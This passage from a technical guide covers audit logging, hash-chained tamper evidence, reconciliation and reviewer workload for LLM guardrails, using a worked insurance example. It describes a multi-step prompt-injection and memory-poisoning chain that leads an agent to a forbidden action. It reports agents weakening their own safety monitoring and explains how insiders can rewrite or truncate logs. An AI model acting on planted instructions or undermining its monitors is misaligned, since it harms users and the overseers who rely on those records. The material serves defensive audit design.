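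The verdict and disposition also need separate fields. Shaw's system can run in a trial mode, where it lets through calls that the policy would deny. It records such a call with the decision `DENY` and the effective decision `ALLOW`. A single field would either omit the violation or suggest that the system had stopped the call.

The content hash lets an investigator check that a stored draft is the one the guardrail examined. The event records the draft's location instead of its text because storing customers' letters in a long-lived log raises privacy law questions.

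The insurer records the reviewer's edit on Tuesday in a new event and leaves the old one unchanged:

```json
{
  "schema_version": 1,
  "event_id": 89417,
  "event_type": "review_decision",
  "time": "2026-12-01T09:37:10Z",
  "run_id": "run-20931-a",
  "draft_id": 4711,
  "about_event": 88102,

  "reviewer": "staff-208",
  "opened_at": "2026-12-01T09:30:00Z",
  "decision": "edited",
  "reason": "Car hire of 340 GBP already paid",
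  "old_content_hash": "sha256:c07a41...",
  "new_content_hash": "sha256:5b13f8...",
  "next_state": "checking",

  "previous_hash": "sha256:0ad9c2...",
  "hash": "sha256:94e67b..."
}
```

The two events show that the draft waited for a little over 23 hours and that the reviewer then spent about seven minutes on it. A single "time taken" field wouldn't distinguish the wait from the review. Further events record the check on the new text, the reviewer's approval and when the mailing service accepted the letter.

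### Linking the events

Anyone investigating the letter can find all its events through `run_id`, because the insurer's software creates this ID when the complaint arrives and copies it into every record. The trace ID can't replace `run_id`, because the trace ends on Monday and the sampler may have dropped it by Tuesday.

SignalForge, a tool that uses a language model to write tests and descriptions for data warehouse tables, has no single ID that links its records across stages. It keeps separate logs for safety, drafting, pruning (removing unhelpful tests) and grading. According to SignalForge's *Audit JSONL & sidecar consumer guide*, only the pruning and grading logs have IDs, and each has its own. The final report and the grading log both have a field called `run_id`, but the values differ. To follow a table through all four stages, an analyst has to find the records with that table's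 name and sort them by time.

This works if the runs are far apart in time. If two people processed the same table at once, their records could be mixed, and the times alone might not separate them. The drafting log also contains only successful model calls, so a failed call would appear as a safety record with no matching draft, and only someone who compared the two logs would notice.

SignalForge does handle changes to its format well. Every record includes a format version number. The developers raise this number when they remove a field, rename it or change a field's meaning, but not when they add an optional field. They also raise it when they add a value to a closed list, because older programs may reject the new value. If the insurer later allowed reviewers to "escalate" a draft, it would need to change `schema_version` to 2.

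An event may also need to preserve a verdict that another check has overruled. *Post-LLM guardrail with hard-rule overrides* is a recipe from Temporal, a company whose software runs long, multi-step programs. A language model classifies each message, and fixed rules then check for clear violations. In the recipe's example, the model classifies a promotional message as safe, but a rule blocks it because it includes an email address. The final record gives the rule's reason, followed by the model's verdict and reasoning in brackets.

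Suppose the insurer had asked a second model whether the offer in Draft 4711 was justified, and the model had approved it as "£900 for repairs plus £340 for car hire". The rule would still have held the letter, but the reviewer would have known immediately where the £1,240 came from. The overruled verdict would be better in its own field, though. Temporal's record has a field showing that a rule intervened, but the model's original verdict is in the explanatory text, which makes such verdicts awkward to count.

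### Records for long agent runs

An agent may work for hours, and a bad action can have a cause many steps earlier. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, propose recording every "state transfer", meaning each time information moves between the agent's prompt, the history of its run, its long-term memory and the outside world. They describe a failure with five steps:

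1. The agent reads a web page that contains a hidden instruction.
2. The page is so long that the software has to summarise the earlier conversation, and the summary omits one of the user's restrictions.
3. The agent saves text from the page to its memory.
4. In a later session, the agent retrieves that text and takes a forbidden action.
5. The software restores the agent's files, but the server running the model still holds data from the failed session.

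A log of tool calls would show the forbidden action but not the missing restriction or the path from the web page. Shah and Kathrotia therefore record what went into each transfer and what came out, with a hash and a source label for each piece. They also record which approval is in force and how many times the agent has used it. Otherwise, an agent that retries a step or resumes after a crash can use one approval several times, which is a version of the double-sending problem with Draft 4711.

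Shah and Kathrotia tested these records on 240 runs, and planted faults in half of them:

| What the log contained | Faulty runs detected | Harmless runs wrongly flagged | Faulty runs traced to the right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry spans for generative AI | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| State transfers, with fixed checks only | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
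| State transfers, with all records and checks | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The gap is wide partly because Shah and Kathrotia planted the kinds of fault that their records were designed to reveal. Their test of individual fields is more useful for designing an audit event. When they removed the links between inputs and outputs, they could trace only 48.3% of the faulty runs to the right step. Removing the approval and server fields, or the comparisons of text before and after summarising, caused a smaller drop.

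So many harmless runs were wrongly flagged because the spans didn't record approvals that lasted from one step to the next, so a permitted action looked the same as a forbidden one. Shah and Kathrotia cite an earlier study with a similar problem, in which a monitor replayed existing agent logs that rarely included approvals and never included times. The monitor's general rules caught most attacks but also flagged 29.3% of harmless runs.

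The transfer records averaged 524 bytes, and writing one typically took between 12 and 82 microseconds. A run with a thousand transfers would produce about half a megabyte of records, although an agent that works from screenshots needs much more space for the archived images.

### A chain that reveals edits

In October 2026 OpenAI reported that agents had weakened their own safety monitoring, so the system under audit should never control its own log. Nor should one employee be able to rewrite the log without leaving evidence. A hash chain provides some of that evidence by including the hash of each event in the calculation for the next:

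$$h_i = H(h_{i-1},\, e_i)$$

Here *eᵢ* is the event at position *i*, *hᵢ* is its hash, and *H* is a hash function such as SHA-256. The chain starts from a fixed value, *h₀*.

A much weaker function makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Suppose a log has only three events, and each contains just the sum offered in Draft 4711. Start with *h₀* = 0, multiply the previous hash by 7, add the sum and keep the last three digits:

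$$h_i = (7h_{i-1} + e_i) \bmod 1000$$

| Event | Sum | Calculation | Stored hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The software holds the draft | 1,240 | 7 × 0 + 1,240 = 1,240 | 240 |
| 2. The reviewer changes the sum | 900 | 7 × 240 + 900 = 2,580 | 580 |
| 3. The reviewer approves the draft | 900 | 7 × 580 + 900 = 4,960 | 960 |

Suppose someone alters event 2 to make it look as though the reviewer kept the offer at £1,240. The calculation now gives 2,920 and a hash of 920, which doesn't match the stored 580. If the person also changes 580 to 920, the hash for event 3 comes out as 340 instead of 960. They have to recalculate every later hash to hide the edit.

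Someone with full control of the database can do that. The altered chain would end in 340, and every link would be correct. Deleting event 3 is even easier. The remaining hashes, 240 and 580, are still correct, and the log looks like that of a draft still waiting for approval. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a system for screening AI-assisted genome design, explains that this works because any beginning section of a valid chain is itself valid.

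The insurer can detect both changes if it keeps the latest hash, 960, and the number of events, 3, somewhere that person can't reach. The rewritten chain ends in 340 and the shortened one in 580, so neither matches 960. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do, makes the latest hash available on request so that operators can copy it to a public log or to storage that can't be overwritten.

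Someone other than the operator has to control the outside copy. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that an append-only log can show tampering, but people must still trust the operator if the operator runs everything around the log. The alternatives in the paper include timestamping services and blockchains. For a complaints department, a timestamping service or an outside auditor would probably be enough.

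Each copy protects only the events that came before it. *Safety Does Not Compose* (2026) uses signed checkpoints that record the log's length, and its proof explicitly excludes entries added after the latest checkpoint. If the insurer exported its hash once an hour, someone could still remove up to an hour of events from the end of the log undetected. Exporting the hash more often shortens that period but makes the insurer depend more on the outside service.

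A secret key can prevent some rewrites, because an intruder who can edit the database but doesn't have the key can't calculate valid hashes. The software can also keep replacing the key and destroying the old one, so that an intruder who steals the current key can't forge earlier events. *Secure Logging with Security against Adaptive Crash Attack* (2019) explains that an intruder can still remove the end of a log. Researchers have proposed detecting this with a combined code for the whole file, but an intruder may then crash the machine so that the missing entries look like the ordinary result of a crash.

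### Events that never reached the log

A hash chain can't reveal an event that nobody added to it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a system for logging agents' actions, states that the system protects the events it receives but doesn't guarantee that every event will reach it.

Shaw tested a system for the same kind of gap, which an ordinary crash can also cause. The system saves each decision to a hash chain before answering, and returns an error if the save fails. Shaw crashed, froze, slowed and disconnected its parts in 70 test runs with 155,946 requests, then compared the decisions the requesting program received with those in the log. The log contained every returned decision exactly once.

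Shaw then changed one database setting so that the database reported a record as saved before it had reached the disk. Over five runs with a database crash, the log lost seven decisions that the requesting program had already received, at least one in each run. All the chains still passed verification. The insurer's database could lose the approval of Draft 4711 in the same way after the letter had gone out, so its engineers need to check this setting even if their code saves everything in the right order.

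The log can also contain decisions that nobody acted on. In the 70 main runs, the system recorded 287 decisions that the requesting program never received, and another 4,548 that arrived after its two-second deadline. An approval in the log therefore doesn't prove that the action took place, which is why the insurer writes a separate event when the mailing service accepts a letter.

Some organisations let low-risk actions continue when the logging system is down. For these, the client program in Shaw's system first saves a "gap marker", a record that the action ran without a decision, to its own disk and later sends it to the central log. The insurer could do this for the minor checks it allows to fail open, so that an auditor would at least know which letters had gone unchecked.

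Waiting for the disk takes time, and a chain makes the wait longer because each event needs the hash of the one before it. In Shaw's tests, saving the event took about 45% of the server's time per decision when traffic was light. One customer's chain could handle a median of 58.5 decisions a second while answering 99% of them within half a second. Shaw ran the tests on one laptop and didn't test a power cut, so other systems will have different limits. The insurer's 20,000 letters, spread over an eight-hour day, come to about 0.7 a second, so even several events per letter would be well below the rate Shaw measured.

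## How do teams search the events and find failures that left none?

By Monday evening the insurer's log has events for almost all of the day's 20,000 drafts, and five saved queries cover most of what an operator needs to look up. The examples below are in SQL, the standard language for searching databases. They search the `events` table, which has the fields from Draft 4711's audit event, and the `drafts` table, which has each draft's current state. They also assume the software writes a short `check_passed` event whenever a draft passes a check. Operators need those events to count how many checks ran.

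### Five queries

Which drafts have waited longest for a decision?

```sql
SELECT e.draft_id, e.guardrail, e.time, e.decide_by
FROM   events e
JOIN   drafts d ON d.id = e.draft_id
WHERE  e.event_type = 'unresolved_failure'
AND    d.state = 'HELD'
ORDER  BY e.time
LIMIT  20;
```

The oldest draft isn't always the most urgent. Sorting by `decide_by` instead puts the draft with the nearest deadline first.

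How often do drafts fail under each version of a policy?

```sql
SELECT guardrail, policy_version,
       COUNT(*) AS checks,
       SUM(CASE WHEN verdict = 'fail' THEN 1 ELSE 0 END) AS failures
FROM   events
WHERE  event_type IN ('check_passed', 'unresolved_failure')
GROUP  BY guardrail, policy_version;
```

If the failure rate jumps on the day the insurer changes a rule, the rule is the first thing to check. If the insurer changed the model on the same day, the operator can add `model` to the query to help separate the effects of the two changes.

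Which checks crashed?

```sql
SELECT guardrail, COUNT(*) AS crashes,
       MIN(time) AS first_seen, MAX(time) AS last_seen
FROM   events
WHERE  event_type IN ('check_passed', 'unresolved_failure')
AND    (check_status <> 'completed' OR check_status IS NULL)
GROUP  BY guardrail;
```

The words `OR check_status IS NULL` are easy to forget, but without them the query would skip any event with no status, because SQL treats an empty field as neither equal nor unequal to "completed". Searching for everything except "completed" is also safer than listing the known kinds of failure. Wu, whose personal assistant had the 22 silent failures described earlier, later built a monitoring tool that recognised only three failure statuses, although the assistant's jobs could write others, according to *Mechanizing the User's Eye*. If every job had failed to read its input on the same day, the tool would have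 recorded no serious problem.

Did any letter go out after a violation without a reviewer's approval?

```sql
SELECT r.draft_id, r.time
FROM   events r
WHERE  r.event_type = 'released'
AND    EXISTS (SELECT 1 FROM events f
               WHERE f.draft_id = r.draft_id
               AND   f.event_type = 'unresolved_failure'
               AND   f.verdict = 'fail')
AND    NOT EXISTS (SELECT 1 FROM events a
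                   WHERE a.draft_id = r.draft_id
                   AND   a.event_type = 'review_decision'
                   AND   a.decision = 'approved');
```

This query should return no rows. Each row is a letter that was sent when it should have been held, so the insurer should run the query every few minutes and alert someone if a row appears.

How often do reviewers overrule each guardrail?

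```sql
SELECT guardrail,
       COUNT(*) AS decided,
       SUM(CASE WHEN decision = 'approved' THEN 1 ELSE 0 END) AS overruled
FROM   first_decisions
GROUP  BY guardrail;
```

`first_decisions`, another saved query, pairs each violation with the first decision a reviewer made about it. It uses the first decision because reviewers also approve drafts they have corrected. The reviewer of draft 4711 approved it after changing the sum, so the guardrail's flag was correct.

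### What a block rate can't show

The insurer held 566 of Monday's 20,000 drafts, a block rate of 2.8%. That figure helps it decide how many reviewers it needs, but it can't show how often the guardrail was wrong. *Persona Guardrail*, which describes the checks on Uber's customer-facing agents, makes this point about its own monitoring. Uber tracks how often each agent's guardrail allows and blocks messages, and uses changes in those rates to choose examples to investigate. To calculate an error rate, it also needs to know which decisions were correct:

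$$\text{false-blocked rate} = \frac{\text{acceptable drafts blocked}}{\text{all acceptable drafts}} \qquad \text{false-approved rate} = \frac{\text{bad drafts approved}}{\text{all bad drafts}}$$

If, as before, 30% of the insurer's 566 flagged drafts are wrong, reviewers would correct or reject about 170 and approve the other 396 unchanged.

| Measure | Calculation | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
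| Block rate | 566 / 20,000 | 2.8% | The reviewers' workload |
| Reversal rate | 396 / 566 | 70% | The share of flags that reviewers overruled |
| False-blocked rate | 396 / (396 + 19,424) | About 2% | How often the check delays an acceptable letter |
| False-approved rate | Needs the number of bad letters released | Unknown | How often the check misses a bad letter |

The same 396 drafts make the guardrail look poor in the second row and good in the third. A manager who saw only the reversal rate might switch off a check that delays about 2% of acceptable letters. The 2% is approximate because it assumes that all 19,424 released letters were acceptable.

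The last row matters most to customers, but the log doesn't contain the data for it. If 30 of the released letters promised a wrong sum, the check missed 15% of the bad letters, and if 170 did, it missed half. The block rate is 2.8% in both cases, so someone has to read a sample of the released letters to find out which figure is closer.

Error rates also depend on what people count as an error. Uber's team tested messages that combined a proper request with a forbidden one, such as a normal booking followed by an instruction to send data elsewhere. The guardrail blocked 92.2% of them. The false-blocked rate across the whole test was 17.1% when the team labelled these messages acceptable and 3.6% when it labelled them forbidden, although the guardrail's decisions were identical. The insurer likewise needs a rule for whether a letter that states the right sum but gives the wrong reason counts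 as an error.

### Trying a policy in shadow mode

In shadow mode, a new policy checks real traffic and records its verdicts without enforcing them. Databricks' log-only setting does this for a single guardrail. Uber runs a new policy in shadow mode on a sample of traffic alongside the live one, then enforces it for a limited share of traffic before making it the active policy. Uber uses the same saved copy at every stage, so nobody can edit the policy between the test and the launch.

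Suppose the insurer wants to accept any sum that a program can calculate by adding figures in the claim file. In shadow mode on Monday, the new rule would have released 400 of the 566 held drafts and matched the old rule on everything else. The two rules agree on 98% of drafts, but that figure is little help in judging whether the new one is better. Many of the 400 are probably false positives that the new rule would fix. But the 400 also include Draft 4711, which the new rule would wrongly release because it doesn't check whether the insurer has already paid for the hire car. Both rules can also give the same wrong result, as they would for a letter that promised "twelve hundred and forty pounds" in words.

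Uber deals with this by having a stronger model judge the message separately. The model receives the message and the agent's permitted uses, but not the guardrail's decision. If the two disagree, an independent adjudicator decides which was right before the case counts in any published figure. The adjudicator also examines a sample of cases where they agree, which is the only way in this process to find an error that both made. The insurer's first step would be to have people read a few dozen of the 400.

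Wu's monitoring tool also went through a shadow period. The tool reads the assistant's daily output and looks for errors that have turned into believable text. Five fixed rules run first, and if one matches, a language model judges the text and must quote evidence from it word for word. On the tool's first real run, one rule mistook repeated star ratings for filler text in about ten sources. Wu fixed the rule within hours; otherwise it would have raised the same false alarm every day. The tool raised no alarms over the next 26 days.

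Before reading the shadow data, Wu had written down three conditions for letting the tool affect quality scores and alert a person: no known false alarm that would keep recurring, either a confirmed catch or a clean period, and an affordable cost. Setting the conditions first is sensible because developers usually want their own tools to succeed. But a clean period is weak evidence. In tests on stored examples, the tool had caught all six of the old failures its rules were written for, but none of four new kinds. It raised no alarms in its first 12 days live, so Wu reported its precision, the share of alarms that are correct, as undefined rather than 100%.

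### Ten missing drafts

A draft that disappears before the software writes an event won't match any of the five queries. The insurer can find it only by counting. Every draft has to be somewhere, so at any moment:

$$\text{generated} = \text{released} + \text{held} + \text{discarded} + \text{in progress}$$

"Discarded" includes drafts that a reviewer rejected or that expired, and "in progress" covers drafts that the software is still checking or sending. At midnight on Monday the insurer's totals are:

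| | Drafts |
|---|---|
| Generated | 20,000 |
| Released | 19,424 |
| Held | 566 |
| Discarded | 0 |
| In progress | 0 |
| Missing | 10 |

Ten customers are waiting for letters that were lost, perhaps because a program crashed before saving the model's drafts. No check failed on these drafts, so there is no failure event. They aren't in the review queue, and ten in 20,000 are too few to visibly change any chart.

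This comparison, called reconciliation, works only if the total for "generated" comes from somewhere other than the `drafts` table. Otherwise a lost draft would be absent from both sides of the equation. The program that calls the model can keep its own list, here called `generated`, with the run ID of each complaint:

```sql
SELECT g.run_id
FROM   generated g
LEFT   JOIN drafts d ON d.run_id = g.run_id
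WHERE  d.run_id IS NULL;
```

The result is ten run IDs, which staff can use to find the complaints and produce new letters. Comparing IDs is better than comparing totals alone, because ten lost drafts and ten duplicates would cancel out in the totals. The list should have one entry for each draft, however many times the model rewrote it, and all the totals need to cover the same day's drafts at the same moment. Otherwise a letter the model wrote at 11:59 p.m. could appear to be missing.

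Teams also need to reconcile the number of check results with the number of released letters. If every letter must pass both the sum check and the tone check, 19,424 released letters should have 38,848 results. If there are fewer, some letters were released without going through both checks, and a search for failed or crashed checks would not find them.

Wu now requires a test for every count the assistant reports, after a nightly summary listed 19 sources as analysed when four had never reached the model. But a correct count doesn't guarantee correct contents. For about five months, two of Wu's jobs called a note-saving program with options it didn't support. The program discarded each note's text, saved the name of the first option in its place and reported success. It saved 327 notes this way, and a count would have shown none missing. The insurer could catch a similar fault by comparing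 the hash of each stored draft with the hash of the text the model returned.

### Heartbeats and planted failures

Daily reconciliation finds Monday's missing letters on Tuesday, but a heartbeat can give an earlier warning. A heartbeat is a message that a program sends at fixed intervals while it is working, and a second program raises an alarm if the message doesn't arrive. The insurer's sum check could send one every five minutes with the number of drafts it has examined, normally about 200. Without the count, a guardrail that is running but receiving no drafts could look healthy.

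The program that watches the monitor should run on a different machine. Wu ran both on one computer, so both stopped when the computer shut down, and Wu lost a day of data. A heartbeat also has to come from the component it is meant to check. One of Wu's weekly health reports showed no problems for three months while it tested the last backup model instead of the main one.

A guardrail can keep processing replies after it has stopped detecting failures. To test for this, the insurer can plant a failure. Once an hour, a program submits a fictional complaint with a prepared reply, addressed to the insurer's own test mailbox, that promises £999,999. If the system hasn't held the reply within a minute, the program alerts an engineer. A second test disconnects the claim-file database from a copy of the system and checks that the copy holds the draft with a `check_status` of "error".

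Wu adds the opposite test, switching off one detector to confirm that a known bad example now gets through. If the result doesn't change, either something else was catching the example or the detector was doing nothing. All six of Wu's examples got through when their detectors were off. Wu started doing this after finding that 67 automatic checks had been running empty commands for months.

Planted failures can mislead teams. One of Wu's most important alerts searched a log for a phrase that the monitored program had never written. The alert passed its test because the test supplied the phrase. The insurer's fictional complaint should therefore enter by the same route as a real one. Wu's tests also wrote invented failures into the live records about three times a day for about two months, so the complaint needs a label that keeps it out of the block rate and the reconciliation.

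A planted failure may also be easier to find than a real one. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026) measured this in *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* by having AI models audit a set of documents for out-of-date statements. The answer key had 47 real errors and 20 planted ones, and each model did the audit three times.

| Model | Real errors found, on average | Planted errors found, on average |
|---|---|---|
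| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 26.2% | 65.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 49.6% | 80.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 41.1% | 83.3% |

Many of the planted errors, such as a wrong file path, contradicted something the models could look up. The models were much worse at noticing an inaccurate description of what a program did. The insurer's £999,999 is an easy case, like the wrong file path, so catching it shows that the check is running but not that it catches subtle errors. Past failures that reviewers have confirmed would make better tests.

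### Guardrails that cause new failures

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi also kept a ledger of what happened after each fix. For six weeks, three AI agent tools edited a private collection of documents and small programs every day, and the ledger recorded 118 failures. Each entry has the date, the type of failure, how it was found, the fix, and whether the same type of failure happened again. Outdated documents were the largest group, with 48 entries, although 35 came from a single day of audits.

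The same kind of failure came back after 39 of the 118 fixes. After eight others, it did not return for at least a week. The remaining 71 had no clear outcome, often because the study ended too soon. The 39 recurrences among the 47 clear outcomes don't give a reliable failure rate, because one repeat is enough to prove a recurrence, while showing that a failure has gone takes time and good records. For the out-of-date documents, each new check stopped one narrow kind of error, but a different kind appeared within nine days.

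Some of the added guardrails did harm:

- A check for dangerous commands searched for forbidden text. It blocked a harmless edit that only quoted a forbidden command, and made the same mistake again weeks later.
- A timer that kept copies of the files up to date ran while agents were working. It set aside and restored unsaved edits 197 times, and some of these interruptions caused conflicts between versions.
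- The command check missed some forms of a command it was supposed to stop, so it offered less protection than it seemed to.
- An agent removed a piece of personal information from a file, then repeated it in the log entry about the removal. The scanner for private information didn't search the log.

The last of these applies directly to the design of audit events, because a `reason` field can easily repeat the private detail that caused the failure.

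A ledger also helps teams decide when to remove a guardrail. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi replayed five old failures on Claude Sonnet 5.5, three times each with the fix and three times without. The model refused one task, and three of the other failures didn't recur even without the fix. In the remaining task, the agent had to update several counts. It failed all three times without the check that served as the fix, but didn't fail in either of the two attempts it completed with the check. The 30 runs took ten minutes and cost about $3.55.

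Three runs can't prove that a model has stopped making a mistake, and two of the replays never reached the situation that their guardrail was for. Still, the method is easy enough to repeat whenever the insurer changes its model. If the new model no longer invents sums in any of several hundred saved complaints, the sum check may be producing mostly false positives. The insurer would probably keep it anyway, because one wrong letter could be expensive, but it might drop a check for stiff greetings.

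The evidence comes from the files of one person, who wrote most of the fixes and settled every disagreement about how to classify the failures. The ledger doesn't include mistakes that the user corrected in conversation.

### Ten failures in one monitor

Monitoring tools are software too. Wu kept a log of incidents in the monitor itself, to the same standard as for the assistant, and it reached ten silent failures by early August. Five of them were:

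| What went wrong | How long it lasted | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor looked in the wrong place, scanned three disabled jobs and logged success | 5 days | Its report mentioned an old warning, and a person traced the cause |
| It read only the start of a document and reported that the document had been cut off | 1 report | A person looked at the whole document |
| The setting that switched it out of shadow mode never reached it | Since installation | Wu tested the switch before relying on it |
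| After the switch, its reports were labelled "affects scoring", but the scores didn't change | 1 day | A review of the code |
| If it couldn't save its report, it would still record the day as "ok" | Unknown | A review of the code |

The monitor caught none of the ten failures in its normal operation, and in the first case it only printed a clue. Wu's first draft of the paper listed eight failures. Wu found the other two through another reconciliation, comparing the list with the record of changes to the code.

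Wu then read through the system's other checks, asking what each would report if the thing it verified had already failed. Several would have reported success. A program that verified the hash chain of an audit log returned "ok" when someone had deleted the whole log. A scan for leaked passwords printed the same "no leaks" message whether it had found nothing or had failed to run. The insurer can ask the same question about each of its own queries. For example, the search for letters released without approval returns no rows if every released letter was approved, but also if the `events` table is empty, so it should run alongside a count of the day's events.

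Of 24 past incidents, 16 had left nothing in the text that users saw, so neither this monitor nor any other tool that reads only that text could have found them. Like Wu's earlier study, this one covers a single system that one person both built and judged, so other teams can't take the number ten as a rate to expect. The study does show that a careful developer who knew the risk could still build a monitor that failed silently.

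### GOV.UK Chat

GOV.UK Chat, the British government's chatbot for questions about public services, uses several of these methods on a large scale. Trendall (2026), in *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*, reported that the chatbot opened in May to users of the government's app, which then had 563,000 registered users.

In GOV.UK Chat, a second call to a language model checks each answer before the user sees it. *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, from the project's developer documentation, describes the format of the result. `False | None` means the answer is acceptable, and `True | "3, 4"` means it broke rules 3 and 4. The software looks up the names of the rules in a private settings file. Numbered results let a team count failures by rule, which a plain "true" wouldn't. The log would also need to record that file's version, because rule 3 could change.

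The team considered a separate call for each rule. *Output guardrails* (2024), its record of the decision, explains that a single call was cheaper and faster but less transparent, and that a long combined prompt was more likely to go wrong. The user gets the same general message whichever rule the answer broke. The record also lists the false-positive rate as something to assess once the system was live.

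The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology gives the most detailed account of storage in *GOV.UK Chat*, published in October 2025 while the system was being tested. The system keeps questions, answers and "the details of the individual LLM responses" for 12 months. Authorised staff can examine performance, answer quality and misuse in an administration tool that logs all access. They analyse the questions and answers further in BigQuery, Google's service for searching large datasets. Users can clear the conversation from their phones, but the copy on the server remains for the full 12 months, according to the Government Digital Service's privacy notice, also titled *GOV.UK Chat*.

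The published documents don't show whether the team keeps the answers that a guardrail rejects, though the "details" of the model's responses could include them. They also don't show whether staff can search by rule number. If the system stored only the message that the user received, the team could count rejections but couldn't read the rejected answers to find false positives.

Some rejected questions apparently never reach the database. The software searches each question for phone numbers, email addresses and card numbers, and saves only questions that contain none. This protects privacy but leaves no record of questions rejected by mistake. The software treats any run of 16 digits as a card number, so it would presumably reject a question that included a 16-digit reference number. A count of rejections by pattern would let the team notice a sudden rise without storing anyone's details.

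*GOV.UK Chat Alerts*, dated October 2024, lists alerts for server errors, slow responses and heavy load, but none for guardrail results. It carries a warning that it may be out of date. The GOV.UK Chat team has since added live monitoring that flags possible safety and quality problems for people to review, according to the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026).

Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that users in the pilots asked about 26,000 questions and made 508 attempts to trick the chatbot into an inappropriate or harmful answer, and that the guardrails stopped all 508. This figure needs the same care as a block rate, because the team doesn't explain how it counted the attempts. If the count came from the guardrail that detects them, it would leave out any attempt the guardrail missed, and the score would be perfect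 however many had succeeded. The team had another way to find missed attempts, because it also read and scored 1,084 questions and answers from the first pilot, about 4.5% of the total.

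## Can reviewers keep up with the queue, and do they catch the errors?

A reviewer who spends four minutes on each draft can decide on 90 in six hours of reading a day. The insurer held 566 drafts on Monday, so it would need seven reviewers to finish them in a day. The number of drafts held depends mainly on how often the checks flag good letters, because good letters far outnumber bad ones.

### A day's queue

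Suppose that 1% of the 20,000 drafts are still bad after automatic repair, and that the checks catch 90% of these 200 bad drafts and wrongly flag 2% of the 19,800 good ones. The queue then contains 180 bad drafts and 396 good ones.

A manager who hears that a check catches 90% of errors and flags only 2% of good letters might expect most of its flags to be right. In fact fewer than a third are. If *b* is the share of drafts that are bad, *s* the share of bad drafts that the checks catch, and *f* the share of good drafts that they flag, then

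$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{s\,b}{s\,b + f\,(1-b)} = \frac{0.9 \times 0.01}{0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.02 \times 0.99} \approx 0.31$$

The table keeps everything the same except *f*:

| Good drafts flagged | False flags | Correct flags | Total | Share of flags that are right | Reading time per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99 | 180 | 279 | 65% | 18.6 hours |
| 2% | 396 | 180 | 576 | 31% | 38.4 hours |
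| 13.1% | 2,594 | 180 | 2,774 | 6% | 185 hours |
| 14% | 2,772 | 180 | 2,952 | 6% | 197 hours |

The 14% in the last row is repeated in the industry. Bhavsar's *Production Guardrails for AI*, a guide from the software company Galileo, reports that one large platform blocked 14% of harmless prompts, and that most of the blocked prompts were requests to review code. The figure comes from a test in *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. The platform blocked 131 of 1,000 harmless prompts, or 13.1%, although the report gives 14.0% in one place. Of the 131, 95 were maths questions and only 25 were requests to review code.

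Even 13.1% is more useful to the insurer as a stress test than as a forecast. Unit 42 tested filters on users' prompts, with every setting at its strictest, and finished before 10 March 2025. The output filters on the same three platforms are closer to the insurer's check. They wrongly blocked two answers to the harmless prompts on the second platform and none on the other two.

The test is more useful for choosing a filter. The platform with 131 false positives blocked 114 of 123 attack prompts, while another blocked 112 with only six false positives. If the insurer had the same choice, the second filter would cut its queue by almost 90% and miss very few additional attacks.

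Each additional check also adds false positives. If the insurer ran five checks that each flagged 2% of good letters independently, they would together flag

$$1 - 0.98^5 \approx 9.6\%$$

of them. That is about 1,900 good letters, or 127 hours of reading a day.

Suppose the insurer has only four reviewers. They can decide on 360 of the 576 drafts that arrive each day, which leaves 216 undecided, and by the end of a five-day week 1,080 are waiting. If a manager told them to finish all 576 each day, they would have two and a half minutes for each draft instead of four.

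Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, expresses the limit as

$$V \times L \le C$$

where *V* is the number of items, *L* is the time that a proper review of one item takes, and *C* is the reviewers' total time. When the left side is larger, either some items go without a review or every review gets worse. Naito cites evidence from patent offices for the second outcome. After a promotion that left them fewer hours for each application, examiners searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid.

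### Bad letters that never enter the queue

The checks miss 20 of the day's 200 bad drafts. These go out to customers with 19,404 good letters, and however carefully the reviewers work, they never see them. The insurer can estimate how many there are by reading a random sample of released letters, but a small sample will usually contain none. The chance that 200 letters include at least one of the 20 is

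$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{20}{19{,}424}\right)^{200} \approx 0.19$$

So on about four days in five, the insurer would spend more than 13 hours reading and find nothing.

A clean sample is also weak evidence that the letters are good. If 200 random letters contain no errors, the insurer can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 1.5% of released letters are bad, which could still mean 290 a day, so it has to combine results over several days. After 15 days of reading 200 letters a day, the chance of having drawn at least one bad letter reaches 95%. If all 3,000 letters are free of errors, the upper limit falls to about 19 bad letters a day.

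The insurer can find errors faster by looking where they are likely to be. Suppose that 15 of the 20 bad letters are among the 2,000 that promise more than £500. A random 200 from that group would include at least one of them with a probability of

$$1 - 0.9^{15} \approx 0.79$$

Choosing letters for review because they make large promises relies on the insurer's guess about where the errors are, so the insurer should still draw part of the sample from all letters. It also has to keep the results from the two groups separate, because the error rate among letters with large promises doesn't apply to the rest.

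These calculations assume that the reader notices every error in the sample, but people are more likely to miss an error when errors are rare. In a 2005 laboratory study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for a particular kind of object missed 7% of the objects when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Searching pictures is different from checking letters, but errors are even rarer in the insurer's released letters, where about one in a thousand is bad. If readers miss a fifth of the errors, the chance of finding one in a day's sample drops from 19% to 15%.

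### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is the tendency to pay less attention to warnings as they become more frequent, especially when most of them are false. Much of the research comes from hospitals and clinics, where prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, wrong doses and drug interactions. This is the closest evidence there is for the insurer's queue, because the doctor, like the insurer's reviewer, has to decide whether a particular flag is right.

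In 2006 Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed the published studies and found that clinicians had overridden between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. You can't tell from the override rate whether a reviewer is careful or approves almost everything. Even a perfect reviewer at the insurer would overrule 69% of flags, since 396 of the 576 are false.

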